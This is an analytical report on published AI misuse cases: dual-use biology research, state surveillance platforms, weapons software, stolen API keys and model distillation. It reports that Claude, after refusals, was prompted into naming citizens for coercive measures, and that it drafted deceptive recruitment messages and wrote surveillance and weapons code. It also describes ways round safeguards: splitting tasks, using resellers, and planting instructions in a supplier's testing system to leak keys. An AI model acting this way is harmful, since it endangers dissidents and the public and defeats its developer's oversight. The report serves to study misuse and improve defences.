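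Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company hadn't established that Opus 4 needed these protections but could no longer rule it out. The model had done clearly better than its predecessor on weapons-related tests, and some outside testers said its performance was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic didn't cite any observed attack or attempt as a reason.

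One test shows why Anthropic was unsure. The company gave people two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who could also use Opus 4, without its safeguards, scored 63 per cent. That is about 2.5 times as high, which is below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as its level of concern. But the 63 per cent had a margin of 13 points either way, and the top of that range is about three times the internet-only score.

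Everyone in the trial also made critical errors, and writing a plan is much easier than carrying one out in a laboratory. Anthropic wrote nine months later that it was still very uncertain how much risk Opus 4 and its successors posed. The decision was a reasonable precaution given how much damage an attack could do, but it can't be counted as a response to misuse.

### Five cases

The table summarises the five cases that Anthropic published. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and most of the scientific detail.

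| Research | Who was doing it | What Claude did | Model | What the filters blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Virologists planning work at a military research institute | Later helped edit research documents | Not named | All the requests about a grant application |
| Bird flu in mammals | A researcher at a credible institution | Helped plan studies, analyse data and edit drafts over several weeks | Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | Similar work on stronger models |
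| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox and mpox | An applicant from a state-associated disease laboratory | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Opus 5 | Nothing |
| Venom toxins | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Helped build a catalogue of toxins and software to optimise them | Not named | Very little |
| Bacterial toxins and viral proteins | A researcher in a national programme | Helped redesign toxins and write progress reports | Not named | Very little |

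Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for weeks or months. The grant application proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. In this case, the virus would spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research can help scientists design vaccines, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. The filters blocked every request about the application, and Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026.

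The virologists had reached Claude through a reseller, which regained access within days. Claude later helped edit documents about the same research, which now described the changes to the virus as a loss of function. Anthropic inferred from these documents that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. The reseller also used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic didn't say whether that model had answered. The virologists may therefore have got the help elsewhere, even though the filters worked.

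The bird flu case is the best evidence that safeguards limited what someone could get from Claude. The virus has killed about half the people confirmed to have caught it, but it doesn't yet spread efficiently between people. The researcher was in the early stages of planning experiments on how such viruses adapt to mammals, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Anthropic wrote that its filters had confined this work to its weakest models, whose help it judged mostly clerical. However, it reported no failed attempt by the researcher to use a stronger model.

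In the orthopoxvirus case, Claude did much more of the intellectual work, writing the main hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. The filters allowed this because the applicant wanted to show that removing a particular gene would weaken the virus. Gounder describes the work as altering the viruses to better evade immune defences, which is nearly the opposite of the stated aim. But Anthropic included the case because knowing which genes help a virus evade the immune system is also useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that ability.

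Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when someone asks Fable 5 a dual-use biology question, the system passes it to Opus 5, the weaker model involved in that case. This fallback therefore reduces the help a professional scientist can get, but Opus 5 can still draft an entire grant application.

Both toxin researchers described mostly medical goals, such as new painkillers. That is believable, since the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. But one researcher's venom catalogue also included starting points for molecules that could paralyse people. The other researcher asked Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in official progress reports. Anthropic banned both researchers for using Claude from countries where it isn't available, rather than for working on weapons.

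### Safeguards for novices, users with laboratories

Unlike the novices Anthropic had prepared for in May 2025, these researchers already had scientific training, and several seem to have had access to the laboratories and materials they needed. Claude mostly saved them time on reading, planning, analysis and writing. Anthropic wrote that its filters had allowed the toxin work by design, because they were meant to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons.

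The cases look more like the scenario of a well-funded team with experts, but only in the kind of people involved. Anthropic didn't claim that any of the scientists meant to cause harm, and it presented no evidence that they were making a weapon. It concluded that the cases didn't show Claude providing uplift to an imminent biological threat.

In February 2026, the only measure Anthropic listed against the threat from expert teams was to keep monitoring what its models could do. It believed Opus 4.6 could not yet meaningfully help such teams. Experts who tested the model found it useful for summarising research and producing ideas quickly, but it invented citations and couldn't reliably tell good ideas from implausible ones.

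Anthropic changed that judgement for its later models. It treats Mythos 5 as able to help a novice make a known weapon. It decided that the model fell short of the threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same conclusions about known and new weapons for Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

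That verdict depends partly on how the threshold is worded. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold for new weapons used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, but now covers only models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Mythos 5 might have crossed the earlier threshold.

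Anthropic did strengthen its safeguards in practice. When it released Fable 5, it blocked the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model instead. In August 2026 it updated the filters so that about 85 per cent fewer biology questions went to the weaker model, though it still blocked dual-use work by professionals, such as virology and drug design. Blocking this work protects against misuse by experts as well as novices, but it also shuts out many legitimate scientists.

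### Thirty-five research efforts

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Claude's help ranged from organising documents to speeding up the research itself.

This review is valuable because misuse reports rarely describe the ordinary activity around their worst cases. It suggests that dual-use biology was a minority of these institutions' use of Claude, though Anthropic didn't give the share.

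The review also covered only institutions that Anthropic had reason to distrust. All five published cases involved people who had got around its restrictions on where Claude is available. A university in a permitted country could have done similar work without attracting the same attention. The link between dual-use research and adversarial states therefore partly reflects where Anthropic looked.

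### Inferring intent

Anthropic argues that people who openly say they want a weapon are probably not very sophisticated, and that more capable ones disguise their requests as ordinary research. Its example is Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons programme with thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. A scientist working on a weapon may therefore sincerely tell Claude that the work is basic or defensive.

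A weapons project can be disguised as vaccine research, which is a good reason not to trust stated intentions. But if real and disguised projects both look harmless, a harmless-looking conversation is weak evidence either way, so investigators need evidence from outside the chat.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that he would look at a researcher's publications, the institution's affiliations and funding, and any other evidence that the country had an active weapons programme. He said it wasn't possible to tell what connection, if any, the five cases had to such a programme. Anthropic may have some of this information, but outsiders can't check it without knowing the countries or institutions. Anthropic withheld the names partly because publishing them could endanger the scientists.

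Koblentz also saw innocent explanations for some of the warning signs. The pathogens already exist in various parts of the world, so scientists have good reasons to study them. Armed forces, including those of the United States, fund research on infectious diseases to protect their troops. He thought hiding one's location from Anthropic could suggest secrecy, but could also mean that a scientist wanted the best available tool. An AI and biosecurity expert who spoke to Gounder anonymously agreed that the cases were compatible with legitimate research.

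Others were more alarmed. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the report before its release, called the findings "chilling examples", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* went much further and said researchers had used the models to develop such weapons, a claim Anthropic's report doesn't support.

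The request for vague progress reports is the most suspicious detail in the five cases, because it concerned the researcher's own reports rather than access to Claude. But scientists sometimes hide details to protect unpublished work, and Anthropic didn't say who would read the reports.

Because filters can't determine intent, Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to verified users. Verification would help a drug company whose ordinary research now triggers the filters. It would do less to identify a weapons programme inside a respected institution, since the scientists' credentials would be genuine. Anthropic would still have to decide which institutions and governments to trust.

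### Why there are so few cases

In September 2026, Anthropic said that to its knowledge no private company, in AI or any other industry, had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its platform for biological weapons. None of the OpenAI or Google cases described above concerns biological weapons, which is consistent with Anthropic's claim but doesn't prove it. Either company could have found cases and reported them only to governments.

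There may be few cases because safeguards deter people. Someone who expects Claude to refuse may never ask, and a person without training would need to get past the filters repeatedly over a long project. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that since May 2025 it had learned of no public jailbreak that worked against its filters across the whole range of dangerous biology questions. It had found some privately, through testing and by rewarding people who reported them.

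An accident at Anthropic tested this explanation. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological filters didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search what they had written for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found a handful of possibly dual-use conversations, but no clearly concerning misuse.

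If many people wanted to make biological weapons and only the filters were stopping them, Anthropic would probably have found some sign of it. But the test can't detect very rare intentions. If one person in a million would try to make such a weapon, the expected number among 50,000 contractors would be 0.05. Many of the contractors may also not have known that the filters were off. The result is decent evidence that attempts are uncommon, but weak evidence about whether the filters would stop a determined attacker.

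Another explanation is that developers overstated the risk. The critical errors in Anthropic's trial support this view, as does the rarity of past attacks. Some experts also think that making a biological weapon depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn in a laboratory and can't easily get from text. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on this idea and may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work, though growing and spreading a pathogen involves different skills.

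A short period without an attack can't settle this disagreement. Even if AI had raised the chance of a catastrophic biological attack to an extremely alarming 5 per cent a year, there would be about a 90 per cent chance of no such attack in two years. Failed attempts should be more common than successful attacks, so the lack of published reports of attempts by novices is somewhat more informative. It suggests that few people were trying, or at least that few were doing so in ways developers could see and were willing to publish.

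Developers may also miss the most careful users. The contractor platforms had no working record of the traffic that the filters would have blocked, so Anthropic had to go back through the raw transcripts. It said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. When Anthropic switched on the protections in May 2025, it had called reviewing past conversations an important backstop. In February 2026, it had reduced its emphasis on this review, explaining that it hadn't found such monitoring useful enough to act on.

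The evidence best supports a combination of these explanations. Novices who want to make biological weapons are probably rare, and the filters make Claude a poor choice for those who exist. Expert teams are harder to assess, because their requests can look the same as legitimate research, and filters designed to stop novices let much of that research through. Other developers could run similar reviews of their own users. But as Gounder noted when the report came out, no US law had required Anthropic to build the filters or to publish what it found.

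## State surveillance and conventional weapons

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes security agencies and their contractors using Claude to monitor people, and engineers using it to develop rockets, armed drones and other conventional weapons. Their purpose was much clearer than that of the scientists in Anthropic's biological cases, who may have had nothing to do with weapons. Usage policies forbid both kinds of misuse, but none of the three companies' safety frameworks sets a threshold for either.

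Engineers can use an AI model to write surveillance software that collects people's messages and tracks their movements. Analysts can give it material they have already collected and ask who the people are, what they think and how to put pressure on them. If the developer catches and bans a user, the user can no longer get analysis from that developer's model, but keeps any software it has already written.

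### OpenAI's cases in 2025

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a surveillance tool. According to the pitches, the tool searched social media for conversations about Chinese politics, especially calls to join human rights demonstrations abroad. The users claimed that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI couldn't verify any of this.

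One user had ChatGPT debug code that seemed designed to run an AI surveillance tool. The code mostly relied on a small version of Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download, and OpenAI saw no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI's models. Ben Nimmo said OpenAI hadn't uncovered a tool of this kind before, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Finds Evidence AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT*.

The cases OpenAI published in October 2025 were similar. One user wanted project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan six social media platforms for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. The user who wanted to track Uyghurs' travel asked only for a general proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records. Neither user had ChatGPT do any of the monitoring.

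Other users asked about particular people. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which answered neither question. OpenAI thought the users were acting as individuals, and saw no sign that whole agencies had adopted ChatGPT. In these cases, OpenAI's models helped people design, debug and sell surveillance tools, but didn't run the tools.

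### One consultant and 25 million SIM cards

Claude did much more for a user who was probably an independent consultant in Bamako, Mali. The user relied on it for most of the engineering of Lakana 360, a platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks, and can collect call records, text messages and voice calls. It can also recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and infer when people are meeting in secret.

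Another part of the platform writes an intelligence file on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records, but Anthropic found that the consultant had designed the platform to get around the law. The component that writes the files required a warrant until the operator had that requirement removed. Anthropic also cited findings by the US State Department and Human Rights Watch that Malian security services had detained and abducted journalists and members of the opposition.

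Claude wrote the software but didn't analyse anyone's calls. The platform runs on local computers with a local AI model, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from using Claude to develop the software further but didn't stop the surveillance. Anthropic didn't say how many people the intelligence service had investigated with the platform.

Two Iranian units linked to paramilitary and domestic security agencies used Claude for surveillance. One built a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and collected people's identities from social networks. The other, which claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition accounts. Claude refused the units' explicit requests to profile people, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many requests for surveillance software. Surveillance may be harder to recognise in a request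 for a browser extension than in a request to profile a dissident.

### From analysing people to recruiting them

In the case Anthropic considered the most operationally mature, Claude helped run a live intelligence operation. The group, GTG-14010, pursued the Chinese government's priorities and was interested in Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from the Xinjiang region, who had joined Syria's new army. It had copied conversations from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned these into Chinese-language profiles, noting who was short of money, separated from their family or disillusioned. The group also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could pressure.

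The operator then tried to recruit people in Syria who might have access to the Uyghur units, and offered some of them money for information. The operator didn't speak Arabic. Over several days, Claude drafted messages in the Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in, and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. Claude refused several requests, including one for help with covert interrogation. Anthropic didn't say whether anyone agreed to become an informant, and had only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

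Anthropic also reported that a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The number of investigations is hard to assess because it appears only in Anthropic's summary of trends. The account of what seems to be the same case, GTG-14020, gives neither the number nor a source for it.

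That account describes one operator who had Claude fill in templates about Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterians, Tibetan Buddhists and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The templates asked for each person's scandals and anything else the state might use as leverage, so many of the "investigations" were probably short, standardised files. Even 2,000 a month would be nearly 100 per working day, probably more than one office could check carefully.

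Other Chinese users worked for the police or state security. Claude refused a police academy student's request for a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. A local state security bureau used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad, and wrote a manual so that its other staff could do the same. In 2025, OpenAI had seen only individuals using ChatGPT, but this bureau was making Claude part of its routine.

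Jacob Klein of Anthropic said AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. China and Iran have long monitored the communities targeted in these cases, which supports his claim. But lower costs could expose more people within those communities to surveillance. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues that the cost of an analyst's time protects many people more than secrecy does.

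### Six weapons cases

Brundage and colleagues worried in 2018 that terrorists would use commercial drones, but the users Anthropic caught were mostly engineers, researchers and buyers who already worked with military technology. Three of the six cases were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

| Group | Project | What Claude did | How far it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-87001, Yemen | A guided rocket and two missile programmes | Wrote guidance and control software | One test firing, which appears to have failed |
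| GTG-27005, Russia | A swarm of autonomous attack drones | Wrote and tested the core software | Simulations, and some code on real circuit boards |
| GTG-17001, China | A system to intercept torpedoes | Drafted a specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages; wrote some software | A proposal aimed at the Chinese navy |
| GTG-17002, China | Software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences | Built and revised about 16 modules | Twelve versions, with simulated targets in Taiwan |
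| GTG-27006, Russia | Buying goods with civilian and military uses | Found suppliers and drafted tenders and emails | Several purchases under way, one described as shipped |
| GTG-17003, China | Intelligence on a foreign microwave weapon | Researched suppliers and drafted briefings | Reports meant for senior officials |

The Yemeni cell came closest to a working weapon. Its members used several copies of Claude Code in place of human software engineers, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all.

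The cell test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members returned to ask Claude why the test had failed. Rockets can fail for many reasons, so the failure doesn't show that Claude's software was poor. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had fielded a working weapon. The cell wanted one of its missiles to have a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, but Anthropic reported no test of it. The company also acknowledged that it could see only part of the programme.

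The Russian drone team was more ambitious than the Yemeni cell but didn't get as far. The cell had launched a real rocket, while the drone system existed only as software and test equipment. The Russian team designed its drones to select targets, including people, and to detonate without a human decision. Its demonstrations used a location in Ukraine's Donetsk region as the strike point, but Anthropic reported no flight or attack with the finished system. Anthropic thought the team's members were probably freelancers with ties to a university. They claimed to have received money from Russia's defence ministry, among others, but Anthropic couldn't verify this.

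### Why the work was hard to recognise

Most individual requests resembled ordinary software or office work. The Russian buyer in GTG-27006 asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, which Anthropic called "individually mundane". But the buyer's briefings to a director described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. The emails to suppliers alone would have given an investigator much less reason for suspicion.

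Users also hid what they were doing. The Yemeni cell hid its software's purpose and split the work across sessions so no single session revealed the whole project. The Chinese torpedo researcher posed as a manufacturer in the US defence industry. Eight of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to the Russian drone team did only ordinary freelance work.

Another Iranian case involved a user developing malware to spy on people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the user split the project into small, harmless-looking web development tasks.

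As in the biological cases, thresholds based on helping novices would have fit these users poorly. The weapons developers Anthropic caught already had expertise and access to hardware, and wanted Claude's help to write software or documents faster. A test of whether a model can teach a novice to build a rocket would not measure most of this help.

Developers also had few earlier cases to learn from. Governments and United Nations panels usually uncover weapons programmes through recovered hardware and public sources, which rarely show how the engineers wrote their software.

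### The tests and filters that followed

Alongside the September report, Anthropic published new tests of its models' abilities in targeting and weapons development. In one test, models were given invented social media posts about protest movements and had to work out which accounts belonged to the same person. A human analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read a typical set of posts, while Mythos Preview finished its whole assessment in about 11 minutes.

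Another test used the posts of 1,697 real Twitter users, with their names removed. At least one model placed 135 of them, or 8 per cent, within a kilometre of their likely home. Most of these people had mentioned something revealing, such as a street or a university hall, and Anthropic thought 23 of the results were lucky guesses. Even at that rate, a government searching millions of accounts could find many people.

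In the weapons tests, models wrote software that steered a simulated drone into a vehicle. Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80 per cent of its launches, but succeeded on only 20 per cent across all nine levels of difficulty. No model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged or trying to escape. Opus 5 did better than the Mythos models, which Anthropic generally considers more capable, so testing only the most capable class of model would have understated the risk.

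The tests don't measure uplift directly, and success in a simulation doesn't guarantee success in the field. But the models had no internet access and no human engineer to help them, so Anthropic treats the results as a minimum. Anthropic uses a separate benchmark, Drone-Bench, to track how close AI is to piloting drones by itself.

After finding the misuse, Anthropic also added classifiers to detect and block requests related to weapons development and high-yield explosives. It expects them to be imperfect because the same engineering has civilian uses. They will probably work better on software that is clearly for a missile than on an email asking for the price of an electronic part.

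The classifiers also apply only to Claude. The Yemeni cell had already built simulation tools that didn't depend on Claude, and the Chinese radar-jamming researcher was using another model alongside it. In Anthropic's drone tests, Kimi K3, a downloadable Chinese model, hit the vehicle in only 1.6 per cent of launches, but it was about as good as Sonnet 5 at locating people from photographs.

### A mistake or a choice of scope

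Anthropic had considered both dangers before it published these cases. GZERO Media (2026) reported in May that, in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of Claude, the company refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Scientific American described fully autonomous weapons as systems that select and attack targets without human supervision, which is what the Russian drone team was trying to build.

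Anthropic therefore seems to have left these harms out of its framework on purpose. Its July 2026 policy says the framework should stay focused on the catastrophic risks the company prioritises most, and leaves other harms to measures such as the usage policy. Anthropic's proposal for legislation also leaves surveillance and conventional weapons off its list of priorities, which are biological weapons, hacking, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make those three worse. The list includes hacking even though Anthropic's own framework sets no threshold for it.

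The framework mentions weapons development as a field that automated research might speed up, but the Yemeni cell's use of Claude fell far below that threshold. Anthropic limits its tests to AI research partly because it considers that field easier to assess.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The evaluation organisation METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported this argument. This doesn't mean METR thought the risk was high. In May, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the published report.

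Leaving conventional weapons out of the thresholds is defensible, because governments could already build missiles without AI and none of the six projects is known to have killed anyone. But the omission meant the framework didn't require Anthropic to test, before releasing a model, whether it could help with such weapons. Anthropic could have run those tests without setting a catastrophic threshold, and it might then have had weapons classifiers in place before the Yemeni cell started work.

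Surveillance fits the frameworks less well because OpenAI defines severe harm by deaths, injuries and financial losses. A system that lets a government monitor nearly every mobile phone in a country might never meet that definition, even if it makes political opposition impossible. A capability threshold would be a poor solution because Lakana 360 depended on ordinary programming, which developers can't reasonably withhold from everyone. Checking who customers are and looking for patterns across their requests would be more useful. Anthropic was already doing some of this, but didn't stop the Malian consultant before the intelligence service had its platform.

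## Stolen access and copied models

Developers prepared most carefully for the theft of a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. With that file and enough computing power, a thief could run the model privately, and the developer couldn't filter or read the thief's requests or ban the account. The misuse reports instead described criminals stealing access to models that stayed on the developers' machines, and rival companies allegedly training their own models on those models' answers.

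### Protecting the weights

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, described two kinds of risk, one from people using a model and the other from "merely possessing" it. Its example of the second was a stolen model that helped someone make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic didn't think the models of that time were dangerous enough for this to matter.

Google and Anthropic both refer to a security scale from a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. *Security*, an undated talk on the FAR.AI website, describes Level 1 as protecting against amateurs, Level 3 against more advanced criminal gangs and insiders, and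 Level 5 against a government that has made the developer a priority target. The speaker guessed that most leading developers were between Levels 2 and 3, though companies don't publish their levels.

Google recommends Level 2, with extra protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals, for models that reach its thresholds for weapons, hacking or manipulation. It reserves Levels 3 and 4 for models that greatly speed up or fully automate AI research. Google reasoned that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons probably lack the resources to steal it.

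Anthropic's May 2025 policy took a similar approach. It called for strong protection against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and employees without access to the systems that handle the weights. It didn't cover governments that specifically targeted the company, or about ten other groups with comparable resources. When Anthropic adopted this standard for Claude Opus 4, it had more than 100 security controls in place, including a limit on how quickly data could leave its systems. Because weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them under this limit, giving staff a better chance of noticing.

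Anthropic now recommends roughly Level 4 security across the industry for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone. OpenAI's first framework also called for security to prevent the theft of models rated High or Critical before safeguards were applied, according to AGORA. OpenAI strengthened the protection and encryption of model weights while developing Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

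None of the Anthropic and Google cases in this section involved stolen model weights. Google also saw no direct attacks on leading models in 2025 by the state hacking groups it tracks. This may mean that the developers' security worked, or that a theft went unnoticed. In either case, it was reasonable for developers to prioritize protecting weights, because a company can't recall stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen password.

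### A market in stolen access

Customers sometimes leave their API keys in public code or mobile apps by mistake, and criminals search for them. They can sell the stolen keys to other criminals. A stolen key gives a hacker free access to a model and, as Anthropic pointed out, makes the hacker's activity appear to come from the key's owner.

The hacktivist who attacked European political groups used stolen AI keys. Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates took AI keys from several organisations they had broken into, and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In all these cases, the keys were stolen from Anthropic's customers, not from Anthropic.

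Many stolen keys end up with resellers, who sell cheap access to models or serve customers in countries where the developer doesn't operate. A reseller sends many customers' requests through a changing set of accounts, so the developer sees the reseller's accounts but not the customers using them. Some of those customers may only want help with ordinary programming, but the virologists whose grant application Claude's filters blocked also used a reseller, as did the studio behind the fake dating apps.

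Some resellers also cheat their customers. Anthropic described a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, GTG-50021, that advertised discounted Claude access. The group secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and used its software to steal their Anthropic login details, which it sold to other resellers.

State-linked hackers also wanted disposable accounts. In May 2026, Google reported that one group linked to China had tried to use a program that registers premium AI accounts automatically. Another, which had targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts into one pool. If a company bans one account in such a pool, the user can keep using the others. Google also found that some users exploited free trials to keep their costs down.

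### Attacks on AI companies and their suppliers

The most ambitious attempt to steal access came from GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel booking and financial technology companies. In one of those break-ins, the criminal took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

GTG-50020 then began attacking AI companies. According to Anthropic, the criminal planted instructions in an AI supplier's automated testing system that caused it to reveal its credentials, including keys for several companies' models. The criminal used those keys to continue attacking the supplier and other targets. A later campaign attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, using a method that had already worked. Anthropic didn't say how many of the thirty attacks succeeded.

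GTG-50020's stated goal was to use a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The criminal tried more than a dozen approaches, and all of them failed. Of these cases, this one comes closest to the theft the frameworks anticipated, because the target was an unreleased model. But the criminal was trying to send requests to the model, and Anthropic reported no attempt to copy its weights.

The case also shows why developers worry about suppliers such as outside testers, who may get early access to a model but have weaker security than the developer. Anthropic's May 2025 policy already required the company to explain how it would protect models in partners' systems. In August 2026, while assessing Astra, OpenAI said it would give outside testing partners recommended security controls for higher-risk work.

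Criminals also attacked software that many AI companies and their customers share. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for tampering with several popular software projects, including LiteLLM, which businesses use to connect their programs to models from different developers. Google reported that the group had planted a tool to steal passwords and keys, then made money from the stolen credentials by working with ransomware and extortion gangs. Google's Mandiant staff responded to many break-ins connected with the campaign.

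Google warned that the LiteLLM attack could expose many organisations' AI keys, but didn't say how many keys the group had obtained. It also described malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that can run programs on its user's computer. Google said attackers were using familiar methods against the less protected software around the leading models, and hadn't made a breakthrough in getting past the models' own security.

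### Copying a model through its answers

A company can use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from the developer's computers. Developers also distil their own models to make versions that are cheaper to run, and Google sells tools for this.

Google reported in February 2026 that attempts to distil its models without permission had increased over the previous year. The attempts came from private companies and researchers around the world. One campaign sent more than 100,000 prompts, apparently to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems detected the campaign as it happened and reduced the risk. It treated distillation mainly as theft of intellectual property, and said the practice didn't usually endanger ordinary users.

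Anthropic described much larger campaigns and attributed them with high confidence to Chinese companies. The table gives its figures. An exchange is one request and the model's answer.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
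| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

The totals cover different periods, so they exaggerate some of the gaps. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day if its campaign ran for the full three months, while DeepSeek averaged almost 900,000. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude, and said MiniMax had apparently set up a reseller through a shell company to collect such records. It gave no figures for either company.

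According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude's answers to help train three versions of its Qwen models. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards made the results worse. Fable's safeguards seem to have worked, but Zhipu's staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

Anthropic's report gives only one side of a dispute, since it contains no replies from the companies it accuses. Anthropic competes with all seven companies and had already asked Congress to keep advanced chips from China. The public can't check how Anthropic linked the accounts to each company. Anthropic also found that some accounts in Alibaba's pools had carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account's pool alone doesn't identify the customer.

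The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a company learned from Claude. For example, over one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Still, Google had independently reported the same kind of activity, on a smaller scale and without naming any companies. Google's report makes Anthropic's general claim more believable but doesn't confirm the accusation against any one company.

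Developers had considered distillation well before these campaigns. In 2023, Anthropic's basic security commitments included monitoring for it. Anthropic dropped that commitment in October 2024, before it uncovered the campaigns, because the models covered by the commitment couldn't yet do serious harm. Distillation remained a concern for more capable models, but the stricter standard of May 2025 focused on the theft of weights.

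### Copied abilities without the safeguards

Anthropic argues that distillation is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Its experiments suggested that a copied model could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if few of the collected answers concerned those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with almost any task. Anthropic didn't include the results in its report, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

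The filters and monitoring that protect Claude don't carry over to a model that copies its abilities. The company that makes the copy can add its own safeguards, but if it lets people download the model, they may be able to remove those safeguards. Even without a break-in, copying could therefore cause some of the same harm as a theft of weights.

However, distillation is a worse way to obtain a dangerous model than stealing the file. The copy may be much weaker than the original, and training it still takes staff and computers. A terrorist group or a small criminal gang probably couldn't train a copy, although it could use one if the company that trained it released it. Anthropic accused only established AI developers and presented no evidence that they wanted to enable attacks.

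The methods and design knowledge behind AI systems can also leak without anyone stealing weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal this knowledge. An employee could reveal some of it in a short conversation, which limits on data leaving a computer system wouldn't prevent.

### What a ban or an identity check can do

A ban removes the accounts a company has found, but the people behind them may soon return, as the virologists' reseller did. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fake accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Banned users still lose time and money, and Anthropic tries to make bans more effective by identifying the organisation behind a network and removing all its accounts together.

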